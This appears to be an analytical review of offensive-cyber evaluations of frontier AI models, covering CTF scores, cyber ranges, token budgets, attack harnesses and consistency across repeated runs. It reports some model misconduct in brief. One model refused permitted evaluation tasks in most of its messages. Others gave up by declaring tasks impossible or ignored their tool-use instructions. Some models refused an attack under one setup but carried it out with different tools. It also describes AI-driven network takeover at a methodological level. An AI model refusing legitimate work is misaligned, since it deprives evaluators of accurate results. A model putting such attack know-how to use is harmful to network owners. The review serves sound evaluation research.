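Expert-level scores are also based on few tasks. When AISI compared open and closed models in July, it used 70 CTFs: 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. If a model went from always failing one of the eight expert tasks to always solving it, its expert average would rise by 12.5 percentage points.

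In the July comparison, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four CTF levels but fell behind it on The Last Ones after step 11. This suggests that GLM-5.2 had trouble sustaining a long plan rather than lacking the individual skills, unless the next step needed something the CTFs did not test. AISI capped each CTF attempt at 2.5 million tokens and each range run at 100 million, so the range also required the models to keep working usefully over up to 40 times as many tokens.

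### The 80% time horizon

AISI also summarises performance on its isolated tasks with an 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

To estimate a horizon, evaluators need a human time for every task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They also need a way to relate time to success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed a common method for software tasks, which Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied to cyber tasks. It fits this curve to the results:

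P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. METR's method measures difficulty in human time. The chance of success is 50% where β equals θ, and 80% where *a*(θ − β) is about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap depends on *a*.

Horizons from different studies are hard to compare. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes. AISI's figure for Sonnet 4.5 was longer, at 16 minutes, even though AISI used a stricter 80% threshold. Sonnet 4.5 is slightly newer, but the set-ups also differed a great deal. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls on the CTFs, and used AI to help estimate most of the human completion times.

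AISI's method works less well now that some models can solve almost all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks in its suite take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Without them, horizons of 15 hours and 100 hours could fit the results almost equally well.

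AISI's error bars reflect this. To calculate them, AISI drew tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and estimated the horizon again from each draw. The upper ends of the ranges for the two newest models were very high because the data contained so few failures on long tasks. AISI had also timed only a few people on those six tasks, which makes the estimates even less certain.

Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, and GPT-5.5 solved its one remaining long task on every attempt. The 80% horizon is useful for comparing models under the same limit, but it understates what they can do with more tokens.

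GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded at isolated tasks that take people eight to 12 hours, but it completed The Last Ones, a range that takes people about 20 hours, in only a minority of runs, even though it had far more tokens there. The difference in human time alone is unlikely to explain such a steep drop, so the range is probably harder for models in some other way.

Even among the CTFs, the time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks with up to 50 million tokens, but 100% on the six longest tasks with 2.5 million. AISI received a newer version of the model between the two reports, which may account for some of the difference. The longest tasks may also not be the hardest for the model.

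### What evaluators see in failed runs

Irregular describes failed scenario runs fairly consistently across models. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex often identified a plausible way in, then lost coherence over later stages or failed to adapt when an earlier assumption proved wrong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 found and combined vulnerabilities quickly but did worse over long sequences and when it had to decide quickly. The company reported the same two weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol.

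These are the evaluators' impressions, and none of the three reports gives the number of failed runs that ended in each way. Lost coherence might therefore account for most of the failures or only a few memorable ones. CyScenarioBench records several types of failure, including losing track of context, choosing the wrong branch of a plan, following a plan to a dead end and troubleshooting badly. However, Irregular describes its tracking of errors over long runs as coarse and says it may miss gradual deterioration.

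Some failures are also hard to assign to one type. For example, an agent might change a setting on a machine, forget the change, and later conclude that the machine is broken. The agent has then lost track of the network's state, failed to repair its own error, and perhaps chosen the wrong branch as well. Two evaluators reading the same transcript could reasonably label the failure differently.

AISI has published counts, though for isolated tasks and older models. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analyses 6,390 runs, in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 CTFs. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025.

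About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of a refusal. Judged only by the success rate, these runs would have suggested that the model lacked skill, when it had barely attempted the tasks.

On ten tasks that no model solved, three other models gave up in 20% to 60% of their messages by declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. The newest model from each of the two developers in the study almost never did this. AISI had another language model label the messages and did not check the labels for accuracy. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* also reports that two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required them to use one every turn.

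AISI's researchers also read a sample of failed runs themselves. They noticed that one model switched back and forth between approaches and another kept repeating the same actions. They did not count how often the switching happened, so that observation is an impression, like Irregular's.

Refusals and missing tool calls are easy to count because a program can search for them. An agent's mistaken belief about which machines it controls is harder to find this way because no standard phrase marks it. The failures with the best counts are therefore different from the ones that evaluators blame for failed scenarios. AISI also made those counts on tasks that did not involve long attacks.

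Most successful runs in the AISI study were under 100 messages long, and most failures were longer. A run ends as soon as the agent submits the right flag, while an unsuccessful agent usually continues until it runs out of budget, so failed runs would be longer even if length did not cause failure.

### Single hard steps

OpenAI's results for each scenario suggest that some failures come from particular obstacles. GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all failed the same two scenarios in every trial. One requires evading detection software, and the other requires intercepting network traffic.

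Random slips are unlikely to explain these failures. A model with a 20% chance of completing a scenario in each run would fail 16 independent runs in a row only about 3% of the time. Repeated failure by three models makes it more likely that both scenarios require something these models could not do. The detection scenario also temporarily locks out an agent that sets off too many defences at once, so poor judgement about when to act could have contributed.

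A third scenario, which involves stolen credentials, is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2-Codex passed it, while the two newer models failed. The older model may have had a useful ability that the newer ones lacked, or it may have succeeded by chance in one run out of 16. OpenAI reports only a pass or a fail, so readers can't tell whether a model succeeded once or 16 times.

*RangeFactory* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It tested four models on 1,148 ranges, built by placing each of 287 attack chains in four network settings, and varied how much the agent knew at the start. At the highest level, the agent knew which services to attack and which published vulnerabilities those services had.

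All four models succeeded substantially more often with this information, while the two lower levels of information gave similar results. Many failures must therefore have come from not finding the right target or not recognising its weakness. Those failures depend partly on skill and partly on choosing where to look, so the result does not clearly support either explanation.

Even when it knew the targets, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 23.5% of the ranges. It still had to exploit each weakness and use the access it gained to reach the next machine, within 300 turns and one hour. Each model attempted each range once in each condition. This gives a reliable average over so many ranges, but does not show whether a model would solve a particular range again.

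### Difficulty as well as length

A scenario is longer than an isolated task, but its steps may also be harder or easier, so comparing scores on the two doesn't show the effect of length alone. If a model scores 100% on isolated tasks and 59% on scenarios, the difference could come from the length, a few difficult steps or both.

Irregular has developed a scoring system that helps to separate them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains how a scenario's authors split it into steps before any model attempts it, then score the difficulty of each step for a human. They consider five abilities at each step: reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, deceiving people and staying undetected. Planning and coordination get a single score for the whole scenario. The total is:

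Scenario score = planning / 5 + ln(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ) − (n − 1))

Each s is the score of one step, and n is the number of steps. The exponentials make the total depend mostly on the hardest steps. Two steps that both score 3.0 combine to about 3.7. Planning can score up to 10, so it adds at most two points.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack based on the publicly documented methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4 for difficulty, which on Irregular's scale is within reach of a newcomer to security research. Together, the steps score about 4.6. Planning scores 4.2, which adds another 0.8. The total is 5.4, a level that requires an experienced researcher. A person could therefore manage every step in isolation but not the whole attack. The same could be true of a model, even one with no special weakness in planning.

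SOLVE+ weights planning according to Irregular's best estimate of what makes an operation hard for people. Irregular's accounts of failed runs suggest that models may find it relatively harder than people do to maintain a coherent plan. If so, SOLVE+ would underestimate how hard long scenarios are for models.

A fairer comparison would test the same steps twice, first as separate tasks and then as a chain. CyScenarioBench could support this, because its designers define tests at three levels: a single task, one branch of the attack tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. The reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not break down their results by level. If a model passed every task on a branch but often failed the whole branch, evaluators could rule out the difficulty of the individual tasks as the cause. They would then need to determine whether the model was making occasional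 errors that add up over many steps or was losing track of the plan as the run went on.

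## Changing the token budget, the number of retries and the agent software

Evaluators can also investigate why runs fail by keeping the model the same and giving it more tokens, more retries or different agent software. If the model then completes a task it used to fail, the original conditions were at least part of the reason it failed.

### Larger budgets on isolated cyber tasks

Until late 2025, giving models more tokens for very long runs added cost but few successes, because most models lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake. To test whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026)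 lists ten runs per task for AISI's tests.

The newer models kept improving as the token budget grew, while the older ones improved less and levelled off. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the first success came only after 10 million tokens, so an evaluation with that limit would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

The evaluators calculated results for the smaller budgets by counting how many of the full-length runs had succeeded by each point. Differences between sets of runs therefore cannot explain the gain from 10 to 50 million tokens. A curve made this way can never fall, so it is mainly useful for showing how steeply success is still rising at the end. This method does not account for the possibility that an agent that knew it had only 10 million tokens might have worked differently from the start.

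Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rates AISI measured. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the five after that would take another 100 million.

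Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on the easier tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical way to get successes, but the success rate may still be rising at that point, so results there can understate what the model can do.

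AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not separate the model's contribution from the agent software's. Older and newer models used the same type of software, though, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, helps to explain why a fixed token budget matters most on long tasks. For 78 CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Tasks that take a person ten times as long required about five to ten times as many tokens, with a lot of variation around the trend.

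Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the strongest models from about two hours to about 14. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably depends on extrapolation. Progress over the past year also appeared faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

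### Compaction, resubmission and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, extended these experiments beyond cyber tasks. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. The researchers also reanalysed AISI's earlier runs on 71 CTFs and The Last Ones.

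Every new run combined a large token budget with two other methods, compaction and resubmission. Compaction deals with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. The lowest limit among the models in the study was 200,000 tokens. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the agent software replaced the earlier turns with the model's summary of them. This let the agent keep working, but it lost any detail missing from the summary, such as which login had worked on which machine.

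Compaction also explains how a run can use tens of millions of tokens when the model can only read 200,000 at once. The model rereads its history at every turn, and each reading counts towards the budget. On one software benchmark, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, most of them presumably old history. Every run used compaction, so the results do not show how much it helped by itself.

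Resubmission let the agent answer again after its first attempt, up to 999 times in a run. The agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved in one condition, and feedback on whether the answer was correct in the other. To prevent endless loops, the software stopped a run when a second model classified three or more consecutive answers as equivalent.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The larger budgets start from the most that published evaluations typically allow.

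| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Work in a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
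| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Larger budgets made a substantial difference on only two of the five benchmarks. On the two software benchmarks, published evaluations already allowed a lot of tokens, so there was less left to gain. But on HealthBench, even 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. Adding the two columns of gains together would count some successes twice, because a bigger budget also leaves room for more answers.

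Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark, especially when the agent learned whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points with this feedback and nine without. The scoring somewhat inflated these gains, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. Without feedback, a model could replace a right answer with a wrong one and still get credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

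They did not measure the effect of resubmission on cyber tasks. Agents in those runs were told whether they had completed the task, but not whether they had made partial progress. This feedback is fairly realistic, since an attacker usually finds out whether a login or an exploit worked.

In the CTF runs, newer models solved more tasks and solved them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, to exclude lucky successes. They estimate that a task of average difficulty was 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach for the newest model than for the oldest. On tasks within reach, the newest model's success rate was also 22 percentage points higher, and it used about a quarter as many output tokens. Solving more tasks and solving them more consistently both raise the average success rate, so the average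 alone would not distinguish the two.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 10 million each. The better choice depends on how far an agent can get in a short run. In this invented example, the long run has the same chance of success on both tasks:

| Task | Chance in one run of 100 million tokens | Chance in each run of 10 million | Chance that at least one of ten short runs succeeds |
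|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with one difficult idea | 40% | 20% | 89% |
| Long chain of steps | 40% | 1% | 10% |

If the runs are independent, ten short runs are better whenever each has more than about a 5% chance of succeeding. Short runs suit the puzzle because each fresh start gives the agent another chance to find the right idea. On the chain, each new run has to repeat the early steps and usually uses up its tokens before the end.

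The Last Ones resembles the chain. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint had roughly a 30% chance of completing it in a single run. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would have used the same total and almost certainly produced no completions.

McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison on their five non-cyber benchmarks, using each benchmark's full budget:

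| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | At least one success in ten runs sharing it | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

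HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are question-and-answer tests, so a fresh attempt needs almost no preparation. In the other three tests, the agent uses tools and builds on its earlier work, and splitting the budget across several attempts helped only near the top of the budget range tested. A new attempt on a cyber range would have to repeat even more work, so short runs seem a poor choice there, but the study did not test this.

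Newer models generally benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This result comes from only 12 problems, but it fits the earlier finding that newer models make better use of a long run. Evaluators who rely on many short attempts could therefore underestimate the newest models most.

### Booz Allen's test of 18 models

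In September 2026, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm with a large defence business, published *The Offensive Frontier*. The paper introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which initially ranked nine American and nine Chinese models. Half of the index measures whether a model can find software vulnerabilities. The other half measures how far the model gets in an attack on a live network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions.

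Each model controlled an attacker's computer and entered commands one at a time. To measure the model's own ability, Booz Allen gave it no menu of tools and no additional agent software. Each model attacked both with a stolen employee login and from outside without one. Booz Allen divided the attack into seven stages, and finishing meant gaining administrator control over the whole network. It graded progress from network traffic and security logs, so a model could not earn credit by falsely reporting success.

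Booz Allen concluded that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out the full attack, but its results table lists four models as reaching the final stage: Mythos, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) infers that a model had to take control reliably to get full credit, and that the other three did so only occasionally. They may also have needed the stolen login, because Booz Allen says that every model except Mythos failed from outside.

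Booz Allen repeated each combination of model and condition but did not publish the number of runs. With the stolen login, Mythos took control in every attempt. If there were only three attempts, a model with a 70% success rate would succeed in all of them about a third of the time. Booz Allen also does not say how often a model had to reach a stage to count as reaching it "reliably".

The attack score is a poor substitute for a completion rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 without getting past the fourth stage, while GLM-5.2 scored 47 and reached the seventh at least once. Opus 4.8 may have made moderate progress more consistently. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had tested 30 models and placed three at the top level. One of them, Claude Opus 5, took full control in every attempt under both conditions. The highest attack score was 86, so a model can finish every attempt and still score below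 100.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. Booz Allen (2026) announced the report together with Vellox Labs Guile, a new product for defending against autonomous AI attackers, and alarming results help to sell such products. In the report, the firm also recommends that organisations adopt this type of defence immediately, and says that its own methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%, without saying how many attacks it tested. This does not make the results wrong, but it makes the missing run counts more important, because outsiders need them to check the firm's conclusions.

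### Claude Sonnet with an attack harness

Booz Allen also connected a Claude Sonnet model to an attack harness, agent software built for carrying out attacks, and reported that the model then "rivaled" Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, identifies the model as the one that had ranked 15th. The 15th-ranked model was Claude Sonnet 5, which had got no further than the second of the seven stages without the harness.

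The headline of Constantin's article overstates the evidence. Booz Allen gives no score or number of runs for Sonnet with the harness, and it does not say that it tested Mythos with one. If every model had received a harness, Mythos might have stayed well ahead. Booz Allen says it does not know how far the Chinese and open-weight models would get with good agent software.

It is also unclear why the harness helped. It may have kept Sonnet from losing track of a long attack or supplied attack methods that Sonnet lacked. A third possibility is that Sonnet had refused some of the original tasks. Booz Allen found that models sometimes refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when given different tools or instructions.

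In an earlier experiment, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's ideas about an attack into the computer commands that carry it out. Anthropic reports that models using Incalmo completely took over five of ten test networks and partly took over four others, but failed almost completely without it. The models evidently had some usable plans that they could not turn into working commands. However, Incalmo also helped with planning, so the result does not show how much the translation alone helped. The five-in-ten figure also describes results across different networks rather than repeated runs on the same network.

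A completion rate therefore describes a model together with its budget and agent software. Booz Allen removed the extra software, which makes models simpler to compare, but real attackers can add whatever software they like. Sonnet's score without a harness would have misled readers about what someone could do with the model.

### Runs that end at the budget

When a run reaches its token limit, evaluators know only that the agent had not finished by then. They can't tell whether it would have succeeded with more tokens.

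The share of failed runs that end at the token limit varies greatly between tests. When agents received feedback in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the limit ended about 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench but only 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other SWE-Bench Pro failures ended because the agent kept giving equivalent answers. Raising the limit could turn some of the TerminalBench failures into successes but would help little on SWE-Bench Pro.

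Evaluators can get some idea of a larger budget's effect from the end of the curve. On the 71 CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could achieve with more. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one.

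A single step can decide whether a curve is labelled "flat" or "still improving". The researchers called a curve flat if it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling, from 50 to 100 million tokens. With five runs of 32 steps each, one extra step in one run is enough to exceed that threshold. "Flat" therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step during that doubling.

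For the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, this suggests that any failed runs among the five were stuck by the halfway point and would probably still have failed with a somewhat larger budget. The same limit may have cut off some runs of the earlier checkpoint, which AISI found was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

Published results often leave out the information needed to make this distinction. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that described evaluations on these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not include the number of runs per task.

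## Repeated trials of agents on other kinds of work

AISI usually gives each model about 10 runs on a cyber range, and it has only a few ranges. That is too little data to show how an agent's success rate differs from task to task. Software repairs and office work cost much less to simulate, so researchers have repeated hundreds of these tasks 10 or 20 times each.

### Ten rounds of 500 software tasks

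Bjarnason and colleagues had agents try to repair 500 real faults in open-source software. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 set-ups attempted all 500 faults ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Each round was one attempt at every task, and scores in the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the model Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst round and 26.4% in its best. A developer who tested an agent once before an update and once afterwards could see a gain of several points even if the agent had not improved. The researchers calculate that nine rounds per agent would usually be enough to detect a true gain of two points, but a gain of one point would take 36. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores vary less between rounds.

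Results on individual tasks varied much more between runs than the overall score did, because lucky successes and unlucky failures mostly cancel out over 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much agents can speed up existing programs, shows the same effect. An agent's score typically varied between runs by 7 to 13 points on a single task, but by only 0.6 to 3.9 points on the whole benchmark. The ranking of eight models barely changed across three rounds. Variation between runs does not cancel out this way on a cyber range, because ten runs on one range are like ten attempts at just one of the 500 software tasks.

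Runs of the same task diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the model's normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, but they did not test this. The first different token may not be where a run starts to go wrong, because many differences in wording are harmless.

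### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks from a benchmark called Thinkingbox, such as changing a hotel booking, processing a refund or giving an employee access to a system. The agent talks to a customer or employee, played by another language model, and uses tools to update the company's records. A run succeeds only if the records end up exactly right, with no unwanted changes. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain requirements.

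The table shows the six models with the highest average success.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

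Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but it solved only 68 tasks (13.4%) in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues give its pass^20 as 17.6%, an estimate they calculated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power and averaging the results. A task that the model solved in 19 of 20 runs therefore still adds about 0.36 to the total. This method tends to give slightly high values, but it distinguishes a model that nearly always succeeds from one that rarely does.

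### Why average success and consistency give different rankings

GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success but second on consistency. Its average was only one point higher than Kimi-K3's, but it had more than three times as many tasks that it solved in every run. Astra usually either solved a task in every run or failed it in every run, with mixed results on only 129 tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and succeeded in about 55% of its attempts at them.

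Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they solve each task. For example, an agent that always solves one task and never solves another has the same average as an agent that solves each task half the time. Over 20 runs, the second agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of solving a given task every time, but it will almost certainly solve both tasks at least once. The first agent therefore ranks higher on consistency, and the second ranks higher on at-least-once success.

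There is much stronger evidence that Astra is more consistent than Kimi-K3 than that it has a higher average success rate. The 95% confidence intervals for their averages overlap almost completely, at 54–62% for Astra and 54–60% for Kimi-K3. The intervals for pass^20, which measures consistency, don't overlap, at 43–51% for Astra and 14–21% for Kimi-K3.

An agent can also be consistent by failing the same tasks every time. Astra never solved 147 of the tasks, but Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of those, so most of them were possible. Astra may have made the same mistake in each run, such as misreading a company policy, and trying again would do little to correct such a mistake. Kimi-K3 usually succeeded eventually.

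Some of the inconsistency in this experiment did not come from the agents. The simulated customers phrased their replies differently from run to run, and Li and colleagues counted technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. If 1% of runs hit such a fault, an otherwise perfect agent would achieve the required 20 successes in a row on only about 82% of tasks.

Smaller studies have found similar reversals. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both averaged 34.7%. Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once in three runs (51.4% against 48.6%), but GLM-5.2 solved more in all three (22.2% against 15.3%). In *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each solved 49.0% of one group of tasks at least once in three runs, but GPT-Sol solved 25.5% in all three and GLM-5.3 solved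 31.3%.

On easier tasks, models can differ mainly in how consistently they succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that require a series of linked requests to software services. The models differed little in the share of tasks they solved at least once (85% to 92%), but widely in the share they solved in all five attempts (42% to 86%).

### Borderline tasks

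Variation between runs comes from the tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. A task with a 95% success rate contributes about a fifth as much variance as one with a 50% success rate.

The number of borderline tasks depends on the agent and the task set. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, and 12 of those all five times. It passed 19.3% of all runs, so it passed the other 12 of those 24 tasks about two times in five on average.

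The researchers found that differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same task for 22%. The variance between runs came from a minority of tasks. On the median task, the score had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 on the 22 tasks where the result moved between fail, partial credit and pass.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran the same agent five more times on 50 of the 87 tasks. Based on the first experiment, they could expect the results of about 13 of these tasks to move between categories, but the results of 23 did. Five runs may be too few to identify the borderline tasks reliably, or something about the model or its servers may have changed between the experiments.

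Sediqin and colleagues also tested five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 180 cases, an agent passed a task on its first run. In 68 of these cases (38%), the same agent failed the task in at least one of its four other runs. A single success is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent can repeat it.

Two other studies found very different numbers of tasks that an agent completed in some runs but not others. In *AgentLens* (2026), the mid-range model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 test scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five and had mixed results on the other 16. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a computer desktop five times each. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Astra's results on the business tasks also varied little from run to run.

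The number of runs also affects these counts. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row, but only a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 had 408 mixed results in 20 runs and would have had fewer in five runs, so its count is not directly comparable with those from the five-run studies.

The same problem affects tasks that an agent appears unable to solve. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent solved seven of those 83 tasks, succeeding in ten of 664 runs. This is not evidence that the modifications helped, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

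### A stronger model that mainly gained consistency

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested agents on 90 cases in which part of a cloud software system had failed. The agent had to identify the faulty component from logs and other records. They compared GPT-6 Luna with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and ran each three times per case in two kinds of agent software. The model wrote its own analysis programs using OpenAI's Codex in one, and searched the records with database queries in the other.

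With Codex, average success rose from 69% for Luna to 87% for Sol. With database queries, it rose from 69% to 84%. But the share of cases solved at least once rose by only two to seven points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell further, from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from cases that Luna could already solve some of the time.

Luna had already solved 84–86% of the cases at least once, so Sol could raise that share by at most 14 to 16 points. Some of the remaining cases may have been nearly impossible, such as one in which the fault left almost no trace in the records. Sol might have gained more on this measure with a harder set of cases.

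McFadyen and colleagues found large gains on AISI's CTFs, both in what models could solve and in how consistently they solved it, but they compared models released over a much longer period.

Changing the agent software had a different effect from changing the model. In a third set-up, Luna had to answer in a single step from evidence that a program had selected. When Luna could investigate for itself, the share of cases it solved at least once was 10 to 11 percentage points higher, but it was about as inconsistent as in the single-step set-up. A likely reason is that the selected evidence sometimes lacked the decisive information, and repeating the run would not supply it.

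Luna, the weaker model, also needed more runs for a reliable score. With Codex, its three rounds scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while Sol's scores were all within about one point of each other. With only one round of each model, Sol's measured lead could have been anywhere from 11 to 26 points.

### Whether agents that vary their approach fail more

Yagubyan examined how agents' consistency across repeated runs related to their success on 19 office-style tasks. Models succeeded 90.2% of the time when they used nearly the same sequence of tools in every run of a task, and 61.2% of the time when the sequence varied more. Variation in the details that agents gave those tools, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relationship with success.

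The scoring explains part of this. A run failed automatically if the agent left out any tool that Yagubyan considered necessary for the task. Difficulty may explain more, because a hard task can make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examines how far task difficulty explains the link between varied actions and failure, using 8,000 runs with four models. Agents were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they used no more than two different sequences of actions across runs, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Among easy tasks, the gap was 7 to 17 percentage points for three models and close to zero for the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Varied actions are therefore a warning sign, but much of their link with failure comes from harder tasks.

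Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggested that developers could catch most problems by monitoring those steps. But the tasks needed about two or three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of the run. The figure is therefore weak evidence of where runs would start to differ in an attack with hundreds of actions.

Repeated runs can also help show whether an agent lacks a skill. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs each. When a model failed because it left out a required step, the researchers checked whether it had carried out that step in another run of the same procedure. Ten of the 12 models had done so in more than half of these cases, so they could evidently perform many of the steps they missed.

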